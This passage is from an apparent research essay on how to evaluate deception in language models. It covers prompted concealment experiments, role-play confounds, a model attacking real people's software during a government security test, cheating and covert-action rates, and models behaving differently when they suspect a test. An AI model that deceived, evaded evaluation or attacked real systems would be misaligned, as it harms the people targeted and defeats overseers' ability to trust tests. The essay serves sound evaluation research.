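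The attempt to vary the payoff also failed, because the models did not reliably recognise which kind of report would make Alpha lose its gains. With positive wording, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been concealing only to protect the gains, concealment should have fallen when it forfeited them. Perhaps the models associated profit-seeking traders with secrecy, but we can't infer their aims from a payoff rule they may not have understood.

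### Whose objective was it?

Shkolnikov's remaining experiment tested where a deceptive strategy comes from. One version of the prompt gave Alpha the objective of protecting its gains and said that compliance staff would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. Another version also gave Alpha a tactic, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis and leave out the tip. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

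The gap remained when the models reasoned before answering. They usually stated their answer in the reasoning, so Shkolnikov cut each text off before the first sentence that gave the answer. The gap was then about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. This experiment was not preregistered, and Shkolnikov settled the rules for analysing it after data collection had begun.

The result shows that giving a model a motive is not equivalent to giving it a strategy. As Shkolnikov notes, it does not show that the models can't devise the strategy themselves. The added sentence is also an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions, so a model that had thought of the strategy but preferred not to use it might conceal more when told to.

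None of the definitions of deception in the earlier sections requires the goal to come from the system itself. A salesman who lies because his employer told him to still intends the customer to believe him, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows an objective supplied by someone else. The source of the goal matters more for deciding who is responsible and predicting whether the behaviour will continue under a different prompt.

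Another version of the experiment was designed to separate the character's goal from the model's. The prompt described Alpha as fictional and stated that the model's own performance would be scored separately. The score moved Gemma's answers by about 6 points and Alpha's gains moved them by 1, while for Qwen the figures were 11 and 3. Both goals had some influence, but the prompt had supplied both, and their stakes were not comparable.

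Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment on deception has established that a model had an objective of its own, because training, the prompt or the surrounding software can always explain the behaviour. It is hard to see what evidence could meet this standard, since all objectives have causes, including those of humans. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether the same objective continues to guide a model's behaviour when the prompt no longer mentions it. Shkolnikov also regards a goal that survives changes of prompt as the more serious danger.

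### Prompts that change what a model believes

To show that the hotel assistant lies, an experimenter might ask it in a separate conversation how many rooms are free. If it answers forty there but tells the customer one, it seems to believe that what it told the customer is false. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this inference is unsafe. The prompt in the customer conversation may have given the model a reason to deceive, but it may also have changed what the model believes or started a role-play.

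Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They therefore think the original prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity, in which case the false statement was not a lie. The 2023 definition gives the same result if Gemini acted throughout as though it were Qwen and would have answered differently had it known it was not.

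Role-play is the more likely explanation for some answers on MASK, an honesty benchmark. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The president asks about a possible breach, which the agent has a reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. It seldom gave that answer for prompts written by real users.

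If the model takes the exchange for fiction, it does not expect to mislead any real person. Under the 2024 account of intention, it would therefore not intend to, although the *character* intends to mislead the president. But the same words might do real harm if the model mistook a real conversation for a story. Smith and colleagues leave open whether this kind of role-play should count as strategic deception.

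A third example shows that a false answer need not be an attempt to deceive. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon and a wrong one will prevent it, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have been refusing as best it could within the required format. A larger model might give the wrong letter without explaining why, which would be much better evidence of deception.

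### Inferring beliefs without knowing goals

Smith and colleagues take their test for belief from Dennett, and it asks only whether attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour, so they don't conclude that models have no beliefs. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, and knowing two of them often lets us infer the third. In the war game, we know the payoffs and can see what $T$ does, so we can work out what $T$ accepts as true. With animals, hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess at the desire.

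With language models, we often know only the action. If the hotel assistant wants to be accurate, its statement suggests that it believes one room is left, but if it wants bookings, we can infer almost nothing about its beliefs from the statement. Asking it more questions may not help, because a system that is maintaining a lie will give answers consistent with it. For the same reason, we need independent evidence about beliefs and desires to apply Thormann's definition, which requires a system to represent the target's false belief.

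Acting and speaking also differ little in a purely conversational system. We can catch a person in a lie if they say the safe is empty and then go to it for money, but a chatbot that contradicts itself has only said two different things. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that can use tools. If the hotel assistant tells a family that one room is left and a minute later accepts a booking for ten rooms, the booking is good evidence that it was treating more than one room as free.

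Even so, an agent's words and actions may not point to a single belief. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

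The model's reasoning suggests that it believed the targets were simulated, but its answers suggest the opposite. Under the 2023 definition, whether it believed this depends on whether it would have held back had it known the targets were real. If it would have attacked anyway, it did not believe in the definition's sense that they were simulated, whatever it wrote. If it considered the harm only because it was asked, it may have had no settled view beforehand. The reasoning and the answers come from different prompts, so they can't show which of these possibilities is true.

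Smith and colleagues also consider using a model's written reasoning to label its behaviour. A plainly stated plan to deceive someone is usually clear evidence, but a method that relies on such statements will label all unstated deception as honest. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that models still struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) later found that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening.

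Training a known belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem either, because the experimenter still has to check whether the training worked, using the same kinds of questions and tasks that leave an ordinary model's beliefs uncertain.

### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural definition compares what a system does with what it would do if something changed. If the system recognises the comparison as a test, the experimenter learns how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves elsewhere. In the shutdown game, for example, the unaligned AI helps because a human is watching and will switch it off if it doesn't.

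Suppose one shopping assistant hides a product's faults in order to make sales. It does so in 30 per cent of ordinary conversations, but only 5 per cent when the sale is already certain. A second hides faults out of habit, in 30 per cent of conversations either way. Both do so only 5 per cent of the time if they think they are being tested. The experimenter compares an ordinary prompt with one that guarantees the sale:

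| What the assistant recognises as a test | Conceals to make sales | Conceals out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prompt | 30% → 5% | 30% → 30% |
| Both prompts | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Only the prompt with the guarantee | 30% → 5% | 30% → 5% |

The comparison separates the two assistants only in the first row. If they recognise both prompts, neither appears to intend anything by its concealment. If they recognise only the guarantee, both appear to conceal information to make the sale. This last case is a real risk, because few customers would announce that they will buy no matter what the assistant says. A control sentence that is just as odd but guarantees nothing would reveal the problem but would not recover the right answer.

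Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting on it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, similarly examine a model's *ability* to distinguish tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so.

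Some direct evidence indicates that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* summarises a study in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models. Removing signs that the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

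In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was quick and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But they suggest that a check that worked on one version of a model may fail on the next.

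A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Mythos 5 treated its belief that its targets were simulated, if it was a belief, as a reason to attack them. Experimenters therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. AISI found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research by two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

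The definitions require *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how far the model has this property. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audit. But according to cheema, Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

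Editing a model's written reasoning can remove only the suspicions it writes down. An experimenter would come closer to the test the definition requires by also suppressing the internal signs of suspicion, then repeating the comparison with and without the guarantee. The experimenter would still have to show that the suppression had not changed the model's goals or other beliefs.
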